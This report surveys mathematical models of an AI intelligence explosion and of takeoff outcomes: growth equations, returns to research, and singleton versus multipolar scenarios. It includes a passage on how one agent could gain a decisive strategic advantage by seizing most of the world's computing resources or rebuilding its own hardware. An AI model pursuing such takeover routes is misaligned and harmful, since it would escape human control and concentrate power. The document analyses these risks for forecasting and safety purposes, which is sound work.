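# Formal models for estimating the probability of AI takeoff scenarios

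## The scenarios and what a probability of them means

An AI takeoff is the period in which artificial intelligence goes from roughly human-level ability at research to far beyond it. Nobody knows how quickly that would happen, or whether it would leave one power in charge of the world or several. Economists, computer scientists and forecasters have built mathematical models of these questions, some of which give probabilities for the answers.

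The argument behind most of these scenarios is about sixty years old. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, the British mathematician Good (1965) imagined a machine that could far surpass any human at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design a better machine than people can. Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would follow and leave human intelligence far behind. He had made the point more briefly in *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata* (1959). History of Information's *Irving John Good Originates the Concept of the Technological Singularity* traces the later idea of a "technological singularity" to the 1965 paper.

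Good's argument implies that machines will keep improving, but not how fast or how far. Suppose the first machine builds a successor that is 10 points better on some scale, the successor adds 5 points, the next adds 2.5, and so on, with each gain half the last. Every machine designs a better one, as Good said, but the total gain never exceeds 20 points. If each step instead adds more than the last, or takes less time, the same process can produce runaway growth. Which of these happens depends on how much each step adds and how long it takes, and both have to be measured.

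AI already does a good deal of AI research. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) cites figures from the developer Anthropic showing that AI wrote over 80% of its approved code by May 2026, and that by August AI completed 26% of the company's research and development work with only high-level human supervision. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, estimated in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic's rate of improvement had about doubled. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) gives METR's range as 1.3 to 3 times the earlier rate, with AI responsible for about 80% of the speed-up. However, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, and outsiders cannot check the 80% figure.

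### What the terms mean

Authors use "intelligence explosion" to mean several things. Chan and colleagues mean an AI-driven acceleration that compresses years of AI progress into months or less. Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012) define it by where it ends up, as a chain of events in which human-level AI leads fairly rapidly to systems far more capable than humanity as a whole. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), from the research organisation Forethought, looks beyond AI itself and argues that AI would probably drive a century's worth of technological progress in less than a decade.

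Other writers use the term in a mathematical sense, in which a quantity would grow to infinity by a finite date. For example, the curve 1/(10 − t) rises from 1 at t = 9 to 10 at t = 9.9 and 100 at t = 9.99, and it has no value at t = 10. No physical quantity can follow such a curve to the end, so the equation must stop being accurate before that date.

AI software could go through years of progress in months while drug trials take about as long as ever. That would be an explosion in Chan and colleagues' sense, but not the century of progress that Forethought describes. This report uses Chan and colleagues' sense from here on, because it concerns a rate that people can at least try to measure and implies nothing about infinity.

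The other terms concern who holds power afterwards. A singleton is a world with one highest-level decision-maker, which might be an AI, a state, a company or a coalition. In a multipolar outcome, several powers persist and none can dominate the rest. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose 2014 book *Superintelligence* popularized much of this vocabulary, defined a decisive strategic advantage as a lead in technology and other resources large enough to allow complete world domination. Such an advantage need not produce a singleton, because the power holding it could decline to use it. A singleton could also form without one if the strongest states agreed to merge their authority.

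### Four scenarios and where they branch

Takahashi (2023), in *Scenarios and branch points to future machine intelligence*, describes four long-run scenarios. In the upper-bound scenario, machines that people design never learn to operate without human instructions. In the ecosystem scenario, they do learn this, but their performance hits a limit before any of them can dominate. They form a network of interdependent agents that society cannot switch off, just as it cannot switch off the power grid. In the multipolar scenario, there is no such technical limit, but something external, such as a treaty, prevents any agent from gaining a decisive strategic advantage. In the singleton scenario, one agent gains that advantage.

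Six constraints separate the scenarios, and the first branch depends on two of them. One is autonomy, the ability to cope with a wide range of situations unaided. Takahashi sees no physical law against it, since a machine computationally identical to a brain should have the same abilities, but he regards the cost of building one as unknown. The other is a system's ability to improve its own structure with a given amount of computing power. This is easier if the design can be divided into modules that a human or machine designer can improve one at a time. Either ability could lead out of the upper-bound scenario, because people who cannot design a human-like mind directly might still design a system that develops into one.

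Two more constraints are physical. Erasing one bit of information at room temperature takes at least 2.87 × 10⁻²¹ joules, and by Takahashi's figures a modern switching element uses about 10⁻¹⁷ joules, some 3,500 times as much. Conventional hardware can therefore become more efficient, but only up to a limit. To get better hardware, a system also has to run physical experiments, which can't go faster than the physical processes involved.

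The last two constraints apply to agents in competition. The first is that an agent spread over a large distance responds more slowly, because its signals cannot travel faster than light. The second, Takahashi's argument about relative advantage, is more relevant to dominance. An agent must predict what its rivals will do to stay ahead of them, and the difficulty of many prediction problems grows exponentially with their size. If each extra variable doubles the work, a thousand times more computing power lets the agent handle only about ten more variables. A slight lead in intelligence then gives little advantage, and an agent would need to be ahead by orders of magnitude before its rivals had no effective response.

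Takahashi tightens Bostrom's definition of a decisive strategic advantage to require effective countermeasures against *all* possible moves by opponents. States have won wars without meeting that standard, and Chan and colleagues think a state could use an intelligence explosion to turn a modest lead in military research into a decisive one, for example in cyberspace. Someone who adopts Takahashi's definition will give the singleton a lower probability than someone who adopts Bostrom's, even if they agree about every fact.

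Takahashi describes two routes to the singleton. In an "outward" explosion, an agent takes control of most of the world's computing resources. In an "inward" one, it rebuilds its own hardware and expands an initial advantage exponentially. He also allows that an agent might get ahead by luck and make its lead permanent before the others catch up.

### Speed is a separate matter from the number of powers

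None of the four scenarios implies a particular speed. A slow takeoff can end with one winner and a fast one with several survivors, although people often picture the opposite. For example, a developer could spend fifteen years on an outward expansion, buying a larger share of the world's chips each year until nobody could resist it, and become a singleton. Or two developers could automate their research within weeks of each other, using similar methods, and both make years of progress in months. That would be an intelligence explosion that leaves two powers. Chan and colleagues note that the spread of capabilities to other actors could help preserve checks on power.

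Takeoff speed still affects the number of powers, because a faster takeoff gives rivals less time to catch up. Although the two are correlated, a model of dominance has to treat them as separate variables and specify how one affects the other.

### When probabilities can add up to one

Suppose a forecaster gives Takahashi's scenarios probabilities of 10%, 40%, 35% and 30%, in the order above. The total is 115%, but this need not be a mistake. Takahashi says the multipolar scenario can count as an ecosystem made up of superintelligences, so the forecaster may have counted the same future under both scenarios. He also says a multipolar world might later give way to a singleton, so the forecaster may have been thinking of 2035 for one number and 2060 for another.

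Probabilities sum to 1 only over outcomes that are mutually exclusive and together cover every case. When outcomes can change over time, meeting these conditions requires a date. One way to do this is to ask whether an intelligence explosion has happened by 31 December 2040 and whether a singleton exists on that day. The yes-or-no answers give four combinations, exactly one of which will be true. "No singleton" includes a world where civilisation has collapsed and nobody is in charge, as well as one with a healthy balance of powers.

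A date also makes a forecast checkable. *All quotes from Irving John Good's*, on organism.earth, includes Good's judgement that an ultraintelligent machine was "more probable than not" within the twentieth century. The century ended without one, but a single miss on a forecast of slightly better than even odds is weak evidence against the forecaster.

Even with a date, people can disagree about whether the event has happened. Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress" at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, with AI as a plausible cause. Anthropic stated in a filing for its share offering that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. After reading METR's findings, Cotra (2026) judged in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that the company had already crossed it. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated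 R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) calls it plausible that the company's July models had crossed its early-warning threshold. According to Infobae, METR warned that the index used to measure progress covers tasks that are easy to verify, and that growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make almost any later pace look like an acceleration. A doubling is also well short of an intelligence explosion, such as three years of progress in six months, which would be a sixfold speed-up.

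The probability of a takeoff scenario expresses how confident someone is that it will happen, given the evidence and a set of assumptions. It can't be calculated from past frequencies, the way an insurer calculates the probability of a house fire from how often houses have burned, because a takeoff would happen at most once. When a modeller reports 30%, the figure holds only if the model's equations are roughly right. Doubt about the equations themselves (structural uncertainty) is therefore additional to doubt about the numbers in them.

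### Four tools

The numbers in the examples below are invented unless a source is named.

A conditional probability is the probability of one thing given that another is true. Suppose the probability of an intelligence explosion by 2040 is 40%. If it happens, the probability that a singleton exists at the end of 2040 is 25%; if it does not, the probability is 5%. The probability of an explosion with a singleton is then 40% × 25% = 10%, and the probability of a singleton without an explosion is 60% × 5% = 3%, so the total probability of a singleton is 13%. The probability of a singleton given an explosion (25%) differs from the probability of an explosion given a singleton, which is 10/13, or about 77%.

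Many inputs are quantities rather than yes-or-no events, so a modeller needs a probability distribution, which spreads probability over the possible values. For example, the front-runner's lead over its nearest rival might be one month with probability 20%, four months with probability 50% and twelve months with probability 30%. The average lead is then 5.8 months, which is not one of the three possible values.

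Elasticity is the percentage change in an output when one input rises by one per cent and the others stay fixed. Cotra uses a simple model in which researchers' labour and computing power for experiments matter equally to software progress, so that the elasticity for each is 0.5. One per cent more labour then gives about half a per cent more progress. For large changes the rule is a power law:

progress = labour^0.5 × compute^0.5

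With compute fixed and an elasticity of 0.5, it takes four times the labour to double the rate of progress and nine times to triple it. Cotra infers that if Anthropic's software progress has become two to three times faster, AI must have multiplied the labour of its researchers by something like four to nine. This estimate is sensitive to the assumed elasticity. With an elasticity of 0.3, doubling the rate of progress would take about ten times the labour.

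Monte Carlo simulation means running a model many times, with inputs drawn at random from their distributions, and counting how often each result occurs. Suppose the front-runner has the same possible leads as before and needs two, six or eighteen months to turn a lead into dominance, each equally likely whatever the lead. A computer draws a lead and a time needed, checks whether the lead is longer, and repeats this 10,000 times. The front-runner succeeds in about 37% of runs. A modeller who used only averages would compare a lead of 5.8 months with a need of 8.7 months and conclude that the front-runner always fails.

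More runs make the 37% more precise, but they can't show whether the assumed odds of the three leads are right. If those odds are 40%, 50% and 10% instead, the success rate falls to 23%.

### The chain of questions

Estimating the probability of each way a takeoff could end requires answering four questions, and each answer feeds into the next. The first is whether progress will accelerate, and keep accelerating, once AI does the research. In growth models, the answer depends mainly on the returns to research effort, a ratio that Chan and colleagues, among others, write as r. After full automation with compute fixed, progress speeds up if r is above 1 and slows if r is below 1. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures of capability and identified reasoning models as the driver. That acceleration doesn't settle the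 question, because a new type of model can speed up progress once without starting a loop that keeps speeding it up.

If progress does accelerate, the next question is how fast and for how long. The time that training runs and experiments take can matter as much as r here. The third question is how large the gap between the front-runner and its rivals becomes, which depends partly on the speed of progress. The gap in months can grow while the gap in capability shrinks, or the reverse, so modelers have to specify which one they mean. The last question is whether the gap leads to dominance. That depends on what a more capable AI can do to rivals who have armies, factories and AI systems of their own, and on whether the leader tries to dominate them.

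## Growth equations for AI that improves AI

When AI does AI research, better systems do more research, but the remaining improvements are harder to find. Whether progress speeds up depends on which effect is stronger, and growth equations compare the two.

Bostrom made the comparison with a fraction. In his relation, as Benthall explains in *Don't Fear the Reaper* (2015), a system's intelligence I improves at a rate equal to optimization power divided by recalcitrance:

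dI/dt = O / R

Optimization power (O) is the effort that goes into improving the system, and recalcitrance (R) is the system's resistance to improvement. A system that works on itself supplies some of that effort, so O grows with the system's intelligence (I). Suppose O = aI + b, where b is the work of outside researchers. If R is constant, intelligence grows exponentially.

Benthall objects that R need not stay constant. A system might find the easy improvements first, so R could also rise with I, for example as R = cI + d. Once I is large, b and d hardly matter and dI/dt approaches a/c. With a = 2 and c = 1, the system ends up gaining two points a year however intelligent it becomes. Benthall doesn't count this linear growth as an explosion.

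Benthall also argues that recalcitrance is high for prediction, which he considers part of any intelligent task. A system can predict better by calculating more accurately, calculating faster, starting from better assumptions or getting better data. But accuracy has a maximum, and the hardware limits speed. Better starting assumptions and better data depend on evidence from outside the system. He concludes that a system can't cause an explosion by rewriting its own algorithms. His argument doesn't establish this, because the limits might be far beyond what current systems achieve. If today's algorithms do a thousand times more computation than they need to, a system could become a thousand times faster before it reached the limit on speed.

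In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) asked how much ability a system gains when it uses its ability to improve itself. He called this the returns on cognitive reinvestment and illustrated it with the nuclear reactor that Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago in 1942. The reaction depended on k, the average number of new neutrons that each neutron led to. Such a reaction dies out if k is below 1 and grows exponentially if k is above 1, as in Fermi's reactor, where k was 1.0006.

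Yudkowsky describes three scenarios for AI. In a "fizzle" (k below 1), each further gain takes exponentially more computing power. A "combustion" (k slightly above 1) resembles ordinary economic growth, and an "explosion" has k far above 1. The case for the explosion relies partly on human evolution. The step from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* did not take ten times as long as the step before it, so large gains in intelligence may not require exponentially more effort. Yudkowsky admits that this is a drastic simplification.

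The reactor also shows how much delay can slow growth. Its output doubled only every two minutes because growth depended on the 0.6% of neutrons that came out late. If the other neutrons alone had given the same k, output would have doubled every tenth of a second, about 1,200 times as fast.

### The standard model

Benthall points out that Bostrom gave no units for intelligence, optimization power or recalcitrance. Economists avoid this problem by modelling algorithmic efficiency, A, which is the inverse of the compute needed to reach a given level of AI capability. A doubles when the compute needed halves. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues report in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) that the compute needed to match GPT-2, a language model from 2019, fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026. That is an average growth rate of about 0.94 a year, where a rate of 1 multiplies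 A by 2.72 each year.

The standard equation comes from the economist Charles Jones, who published it in 1995 as a model of technology in general:

dA/dt = δ L^λ A^(1−β)

L is the amount of research labour and δ is a constant for how productive it is. The exponent λ is usually below 1, because researchers who work at the same time duplicate some of each other's work. With λ = 0.6, twice as many researchers make progress about 1.5 times as fast. The exponent β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. This is clearer after dividing both sides by A, which gives the growth rate g:

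g = δ L^λ A^(−β)

With β = 0.4 and a fixed number of researchers, every doubling of A cuts its growth rate by about 24%. Progress therefore slows unless the workforce keeps growing. If the workforce grows by 10% a year, the growth rate of A settles at λ/β times 10%. The ratio λ/β is called the returns to research effort, r.

After full automation, AI supplies all the labour. If C is the compute that runs the AI researchers, then L = C × A, because doubling efficiency lets the same chips do twice as much work. (This assumes that improvements in training also make AI cheaper to run.) Substituting for L gives

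dA/dt = δ C^λ A^(1+λ−β)

and dividing by A gives

g = δ C^λ A^(λ−β)

If compute is fixed, A is the only thing on the right that changes. There are three cases:

- If r is below 1, λ is smaller than β, and the growth rate falls as A rises.
- If r equals 1, the exponent is zero and A grows exponentially at a constant rate.
- If r is above 1, the growth rate rises as A rises, so progress keeps accelerating without any more chips or people.

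In the last case the equation has a date at which A becomes infinite. Since g varies as A^(λ−β), a 1% rise in A raises g by (λ−β)%. A grows at the rate g, so g grows at the rate (λ−β)g, which means that dg/dt = (λ−β)g². It follows that 1/g falls by λ−β every year. If g is the growth rate at the start, 1/g reaches zero after

t* = 1 / (g(λ−β)) years

*A Mathematical Framework for AI Singularity* (Jafari, Ozcinar and Anbarjafari, 2025) proves more generally that if capability grows at least as fast as such an equation implies, it becomes infinite no later than t*.

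For example, suppose λ = 0.6, β = 0.4 and g starts at 1, close to the recent average. Then r is 1.5, and A becomes infinite after 1/(1 × 0.2) = 5 years. The table compares this case with β = 0.6 and β = 0.9, showing A as a multiple of its starting value.

| Years after full automation | r = 0.67 | r = 1 | r = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.4 | 2.7 | 3.1 |
| 2 | 4.8 | 7.4 | 13 |
| 3 | 8.5 | 20 | 98 |
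| 4 | 14 | 55 | 3,125 |

The three cases are hard to tell apart after a year. Even when r is 0.67, A grows about a hundredfold in ten years.

Forecasting the date requires both λ and β, because their ratio r doesn't determine it. With λ = 0.3 and β = 0.2, r is still 1.5, but λ − β is 0.1 and the date moves from five years away to ten. Adding compute brings the date forward, since C^λ multiplies the growth rate, but doesn't affect whether r is above 1.

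The meaning of r varies between papers. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) uses it for the whole exponent, 1+λ−β, rather than the ratio λ/β. Both quantities equal 1 when λ = β, but they generally differ otherwise. In the five-year example, the ratio is 1.5 and the exponent is 1.2. Someone who mistook 1.2 for the ratio and kept λ at 0.6 would get β = 0.5 and a time of ten years instead of five.

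Cunningham and colleagues state the same condition in terms of elasticity. Acceleration sustains itself if a 1% rise in A increases dA/dt by more than 1% while outside inputs stay fixed. Existing knowledge contributes 1−β to this elasticity and AI labour contributes λ, so the total exceeds 1 exactly when λ exceeds β. In their fuller models, contributions from several linked loops add up the same way.

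An explosion in this model is one of efficiency, not necessarily of intelligence. Ord regards it as something of a lower bound, because AI could also do research that makes it more intelligent, and presumably would if that worked better. But Cunningham and colleagues note that efficiency could accelerate while capability does not, for example if there were a hard limit on what models can do.

### Faster than exponential, but never infinite

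In the standard model, growth is either exponential or slower, or it becomes infinite at a finite date. Ord shows that this is a result of using a power of A, and that other equations allow something in between. Take

dA/dt = A log A

The growth rate here is log A, which rises without limit, so A eventually overtakes every exponential. From a starting value of 10, A reaches about 520 after one unit of time, 25 million after two and 10²⁰ after three. Ord calls growth singular if it becomes infinite at a finite date. A is finite at every date, so its growth is super-exponential but not singular.

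If dA/dt = f(A), a small rise dA takes time dA/f(A). Growth is singular if the sum of these times, from the starting value of A to infinity, is finite. The sum is finite for f(A) = A^1.001 but not for f(A) = A log A.

Ord suggests that A log A could arise if A is the number of AI researchers and each one's output is proportional to log A because they learn a little from each other. He considers this a narrow possibility, since even slight duplication of work or depletion of ideas would rule it out. But he thinks the fact that improvement comes in steps makes growth without a singularity much more likely.

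### Generation time

A differential equation treats improvement as continuous, but an AI has to design, train and test its successor before the successor can do any research. Ord calls the time this takes the generation time. Suppose capability starts at 1 and each generation adds the square of its own capability. In the continuous version of this model, capability becomes infinite after one unit of time. With discrete generations, it goes from 1 to 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and 3,263,442, but remains finite after any finite number of generations. If there is a minimum generation time, however short, only a finite number of generations fit into any finite period, so capability cannot become infinite in that period for any finite gain per generation.

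Singular growth therefore requires infinitely many generations in a finite time, which can happen if each generation is short enough compared with the last. In *The time scale of artificial intelligence* (1985), the computer scientist Solomonoff noted that the cost of computing halved about every four years, and argued that an artificial research community as large as the human one would cut this to two. Ord uses a simplified version in which the first doubling of computing speed takes 2 years. The AI researchers then run twice as fast, so the next doubling takes 1 year, the one after that half a year, and so on. Infinitely many doublings therefore take a total of 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4 years.

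Now suppose that no doubling can take less than 3 months. The first four take 2 years, 1 year, 6 months and 3 months, and every later one also takes 3 months. After four years, speed has risen 32-fold instead of becoming infinite, and from then on it grows exponentially, by a factor of 16 every year.

Solomonoff's own model was continuous and included money. The size of the research community, c, grew in proportion to R, the rate of spending on AI researchers. R = 1 would buy the equivalent of the whole human community in a year at constant prices. At that rate, he calculated that c would become infinite after 4.62 years. With R = 0.1 it took 11.11 years, and with R = 0.01 it took 21.51 years, less than five times as long as with R = 1. Solomonoff took the infinity as a sign that the equations would fail near that date, and claimed only that the community would probably grow at least a hundredfold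 during the 11 years in the R = 0.1 case.

A singularity is possible even if generation times shrink more slowly than by repeated halving. In papers from 1999 and 2003 that Ord cites, the roboticist Hans Moravec worked out how quickly machines have to speed up. If the nth generation takes 2/n² years, infinitely many generations take about 3.3 years. If it takes 2/n years, the total grows without limit and there is no singularity. The boundary is very close to the second case, since the nth generation has to be faster than the first by a factor slightly greater than n log n log log n, and so on.

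Ord combines these results in a theorem. Growth in steps is singular if and only if it meets two conditions:

- The Zeno condition: the generation times add up to a finite total.
- The boundlessness condition: the gains in A add up to infinity.

Growth is singular only if both conditions hold. If generation times shrink as 1/n, their sum is infinite, so growth is not singular even when every generation multiplies A by 2^A. The sum is finite if they shrink as 1/n^1.01, and growth is then singular even when the nth generation adds only 1/n to A.

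The theorem implies that generation time matters more than the size of each improvement, and Ord thinks it very unlikely that generation times can approach zero. Some loops might take only seconds, such as an AI rewriting the software tools around it. But these cover only a small part of what makes a better AI researcher, and he expects their gains to run out quickly if nothing else changes. A new pretraining method takes months, and a new generation of chipmaking equipment can take decades. He concludes that if growth is super-exponential at all, the default is super-exponential growth without a singularity.

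This matters less for safety than it might seem. In Ord's example, AI makes research ten times faster but never accelerates it further. A decade of progress would then take a year, even though the growth curve would have the same shape as before.

### Phases, ceilings and measurement

If generation time has a minimum and capability has a ceiling, Ord expects an explosion to have four phases. At first, people do the research, and capability grows exponentially at a human pace. As AI takes over the research, generation times fall and the growth rate climbs, making growth super-exponential. Once generation times reach their minimum, growth is exponential again but much faster. Finally, capability nears its ceiling and levels off. The sequence assumes that each generation improves on the last by a constant proportion.

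The ceiling could be well below the limits of intelligence, because silicon chips, neural networks and the available training data each have limits at which an explosion might stall. Jafari and colleagues derive caps on growth from a facility's power supply, cooling and memory bandwidth. In the Google DeepMind report *From AGI to ASI*, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) also expect such frictions to slow growth into an S-curve long before any singularity, but they say that nobody knows when this would start.

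Ord argues that early data can't establish whether growth is singular without strong assumptions about the equation, because the answer depends on the whole curve, including the part that hasn't happened yet. Suppose a measure of capability grows by 10% in one month, 20% in the next and 30% in the one after. If the monthly rate keeps rising by ten percentage points, capability grows roughly as e^(0.05t²), which is finite at every date, even though a rising growth rate implies a coming singularity in the standard model. An elasticity above 1 is still evidence for an explosion, and one below 1 is evidence against it. But Cunningham and colleagues warn that elasticities can change, so acceleration that sustains itself now may not continue.

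The shape of the curve also depends on the measure. Chess programs have improved roughly linearly in Elo, the standard rating for players. But Elo is a logarithmic scale, so each fixed gain in rating multiplies the odds of beating a given opponent by a fixed factor. Measured by those odds, the same programs have improved roughly exponentially. A singularity would appear on either scale, because the logarithm of a quantity that becomes infinite also becomes infinite.

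However, some measures can become infinite without anything dramatic happening. For example, a system that never fails has an infinite mean time between failures, although its reliability has only reached 100%. Ord says that METR's time horizon, which measures the length of tasks AI can complete by how long they take a skilled person, is somewhat like this. An infinite time horizon would mean perfect reliability on the kinds of tasks in the test, but the system might still be poor at other kinds.

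### Recursive criticality

Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, builds the delay into the model from the start. He asks whether a small improvement in AI leads, through the research it makes possible, to a larger or smaller improvement later. The answer depends on a ratio:

R_AI = χa / σ

Here a is how much an improvement in AI could raise research productivity, χ is the fraction of this that remains after testing, training and deployment, and σ is how much harder further progress becomes. Suppose a 1% improvement could raise productivity by 2%, half of that remains, and further progress becomes 0.8% harder. Then R_AI is 2 × 0.5/0.8 = 1.25. Small gains amplify when R_AI is above 1 and die away when it is below 1.

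This is close to the standard model. If Burtsev's measure of capability is the logarithm of A, and the terms are constant, χa corresponds to λ and σ to β, so R_AI equals r. Burtsev also shows that, as in Fermi's reactor, the delay limits the speed of growth without changing the threshold. However much research a developer does, a small gain can't amplify faster than the rate ln(R_AI)/τ, where τ is the delay. With R_AI = 1.5 and a delay of six months, the effect of a gain takes at least ten months to double. Cutting the delay to three months would halve that minimum.

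In the version Burtsev simulates, progress gets harder without limit as capability approaches the maximum for a given research paradigm, so R_AI eventually falls below 1 and amplification stops. A new paradigm could start it again. He puts human-level AI halfway to the maximum and superintelligence 80% of the way, sets the delay to six months, and varies only the parameter a. The peak values of R_AI in the table follow from his formula.

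| Scenario | Peak R_AI | Years to human-level AI | Years to superintelligence | Gap in years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No feedback | 0 | 24 | 96 | 72 |
| Smooth scaling | 0.2 | 21.4 | 74.1 | 52.8 |
| Weak supercriticality | 1.1 | 12.9 | 24.7 | 11.8 |
| Transient takeoff | 2.1 | 8.4 | 11.1 | 2.7 |
| Rapid transition | 5.3 | 4.5 | 5.0 | 0.45 |

Burtsev offers these scenarios as illustrations rather than forecasts. He chose the 24 years to match surveys of experts, and there is not yet enough data to determine a, χ or σ. The scenarios do show little sudden change at the threshold. Feedback that stays below it still brings superintelligence forward by 22 years. In the weak scenario, R_AI barely passes 1 and drops back well before human-level AI, yet the gap shrinks from 72 years to 12.

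Burtsev also finds that a group of developers can pass the threshold when none of them does so alone. Suppose two laboratories each have a ratio of 0.7 from their own work, and each gains another 0.5 from the other's improvements. The ratio for the pair is 1.2, but someone who measured only each laboratory's internal ratio would conclude that progress would fizzle.

### A threshold, a date and a ceiling

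To estimate a probability, a modeller can take a threshold and a date from the standard equation but has to add a ceiling on A. Suppose the growth rate is 1 at full automation, λ−β is equally likely to be 0.3, 0.1, −0.1 or −0.3, and A can rise at most a thousandfold. All these numbers are invented. To keep the example simple, growth follows the equation until A reaches the ceiling and then stops.

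| λ−β | Date of the singularity, with no ceiling | Years to a thousandfold rise | Growth rate by then, compared with the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 3.3 years | 2.9 | 7.9 times |
| 0.1 | 10 years | 5.0 | 2.0 times |
| −0.1 | never | 10 | 0.5 times |
| −0.3 | never | 23 | 0.13 times |

The probability that r is above 1 is 50%. But if an intelligence explosion requires a sixfold speed-up, only the first case reaches it, so the probability of an explosion is 25%. With a ceiling at a tenfold rise, even the first case only doubles its growth rate, so the probability is zero. With no ceiling, both cases where r is above 1 pass a sixfold speed-up, so the probability is 50%, although a minimum generation time could still prevent an explosion.

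These figures measure the speed-up from the moment of full automation. If automation had already made research three times faster than under human researchers, the growth rate would only have to double from there, and the case with λ−β = 0.1 would fall just short of qualifying at the thousandfold ceiling. The probability of an explosion therefore depends on the ceiling and the starting speed as well as on r.

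## Measuring the returns to AI research

Nobody can observe fully automated research before it exists, so every estimate of r comes from years in which people did most of the work. In the standard equation, steady growth means that A grows λ/β times as fast as research effort, so dividing one growth rate by the other gives r:

r = λ/β = growth rate of A / growth rate of research effort

If efficiency doubles every year while effort doubles every two years, r is 2.

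Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, call this the naive method and apply it to the US economy. Total factor productivity, which measures how much an economy produces from given amounts of labour and capital, grew by 1.41% a year from 1948 to 2014, while research inputs grew by 5.15% a year. Dividing the first rate by the second gives an r of about 0.27.

The naive method needs very little data, but it can be badly wrong when growth isn't steady. Suppose (with invented numbers) that λ is 0.3 and β is 0.2, so the true r is 1.5, and that effort has long grown at a rate of 0.5 a year. Efficiency then grows at 0.75. If the growth rate of effort suddenly doubles to 1, the growth rate of efficiency will eventually double too, but in the first year it rises only to 0.86. Dividing efficiency's growth rate by effort's during that year gives an estimate of r below 0.9, which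 wrongly implies that progress would fizzle out.

With enough data, a statistician can fit the whole equation instead. Linear regression is the simplest method, but it works only if A rises in every period. Maximum likelihood adds random noise to the equation and finds the values of λ and β that make the observed data most probable. Bayesian inference starts with a broad range of plausible values and uses the data to narrow it. It can give an answer even with fewer data points than unknowns, but the starting range then strongly affects the result.

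Erdil and colleagues fitted the American data by maximum likelihood and got an r of about 0.25, close to the naive figure. They had much less success estimating the two exponents, λ and β, because productivity and research inputs rose together so closely. With a correlation of 0.974, 67 years of data held about as much information about λ and β separately as three independent years would have. The data did not even establish that λ was above zero, meaning that more research had raised productivity at all. If that is assumed, such data can give a fairly precise r, but λ − β, which sets the speed of an explosion, remains almost unknown.

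### The two growth rates

For AI, both growth rates are uncertain. Researchers can't observe algorithmic efficiency directly, so they have to infer it. One way is to pick a benchmark score and track how much compute the best methods need to reach it. Another is to fit a formula that predicts performance from compute, and attribute any remaining improvement to software.

Cunningham and colleagues collect the published figures for language models. Ho and co-authors estimated in 2024 that efficiency in pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from a huge body of text, triples each year. In 2025, Whitfill and co-authors estimated the gain for the whole development process at 3.5 times a year, while Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026) puts it at 10 times. Gundlach and co-authors found that the gain in pretraining rises with scale, from 1.5 times a year for small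 runs to 2.5 times for the largest. If effort grows at the same rate either way, a gain of 10 times a year implies an r twice as high as a gain of 3 times.

Research effort has to combine people with chips. Cunningham and colleagues weight the growth rate of each input by its share of spending:

growth rate of effort = S_L g_L + S_E g_E + S_K g_K

L is research staff, E is compute for experiments, K is compute for running AI researchers (inference compute), and each S is a share of research and development spending. These weights make sense if companies spend efficiently. An efficient company that would get more research from an extra dollar of chips than from an extra dollar of salaries buys more chips until both would add the same amount of research. At that point each input's share of spending equals its elasticity.

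The data on all three inputs are poor. Staff numbers at leading developers have grown two- to threefold a year, but they include employees who are not researchers. The best available figure for experiments is that OpenAI used about 90% of its research and development compute on them in 2024 and 10% on final training runs, but the formula uses a share of all spending. For the growth of experimental compute, Cunningham and colleagues substitute the growth of the total stock of AI chips, which is about 3.3-fold a year.

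They found no data on spending on inference for research. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to internal coding inference had grown 100-fold in six months. If the amount of that compute grew as fast as its share, inference averaged 5% of spending over that period, and the other inputs kept tripling each year, effort would have grown at a rate of about 1.5 a year instead of 1.1. With efficiency still tripling each year, the naive r would fall from 1 to 0.73, but this would overstate the real fall because efficiency takes time to respond to effort.

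Growth in inflation-adjusted total spending would serve the same purpose without requiring shares. But nobody has a suitable price index for AI research, where chip prices fall quickly and wages don't.

### Estimates of r for AI

Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, estimated r for computer vision, reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error) and language models. They measured effort by the number of papers in each field, using the OpenAlex database. They had only one average growth rate for output in each field, so they assumed constant progress and used the Bayesian method, with starting ranges broad enough that they didn't determine the result.

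Chan and colleagues' central estimates of r lie between 1.2 and 1.9, and the highest is for language models. The 90% interval for language models is 1.07 to 3.21, the only one entirely above 1. The other two are 0.73 to 2.09 and 0.38 to 2.71. These intervals reflect uncertainty about the numbers, but not about whether the equation is right or whether papers are a good measure of effort.

Ho and Whitfill also made an estimate without papers, using OpenAI's inputs from 2022 to 2025. Compute spending grew 3.7-fold a year (an exponential rate of 1.3) and staff grew 2.3-fold (a rate of 0.85). They based the weights on OpenAI's 2024 budget of $700 million for salaries and $1 billion for research compute, which gives compute a share of 59%. Adjusting for research staff, equity and other costs raised this to about 75%, and they took 67% as a compromise. With that weight, research effort grew at a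 rate of about 1.15 a year. Dividing the growth rate of efficiency, 1.1, by this figure gives an r of about 0.96.

The gap between 0.96 and 1.9 comes largely from different measures of effort. Under the naive method, if efficiency tripled each year, an r of 1.9 would mean that effort grew by about 80% a year, whereas in the OpenAI figures it more than tripled each year.

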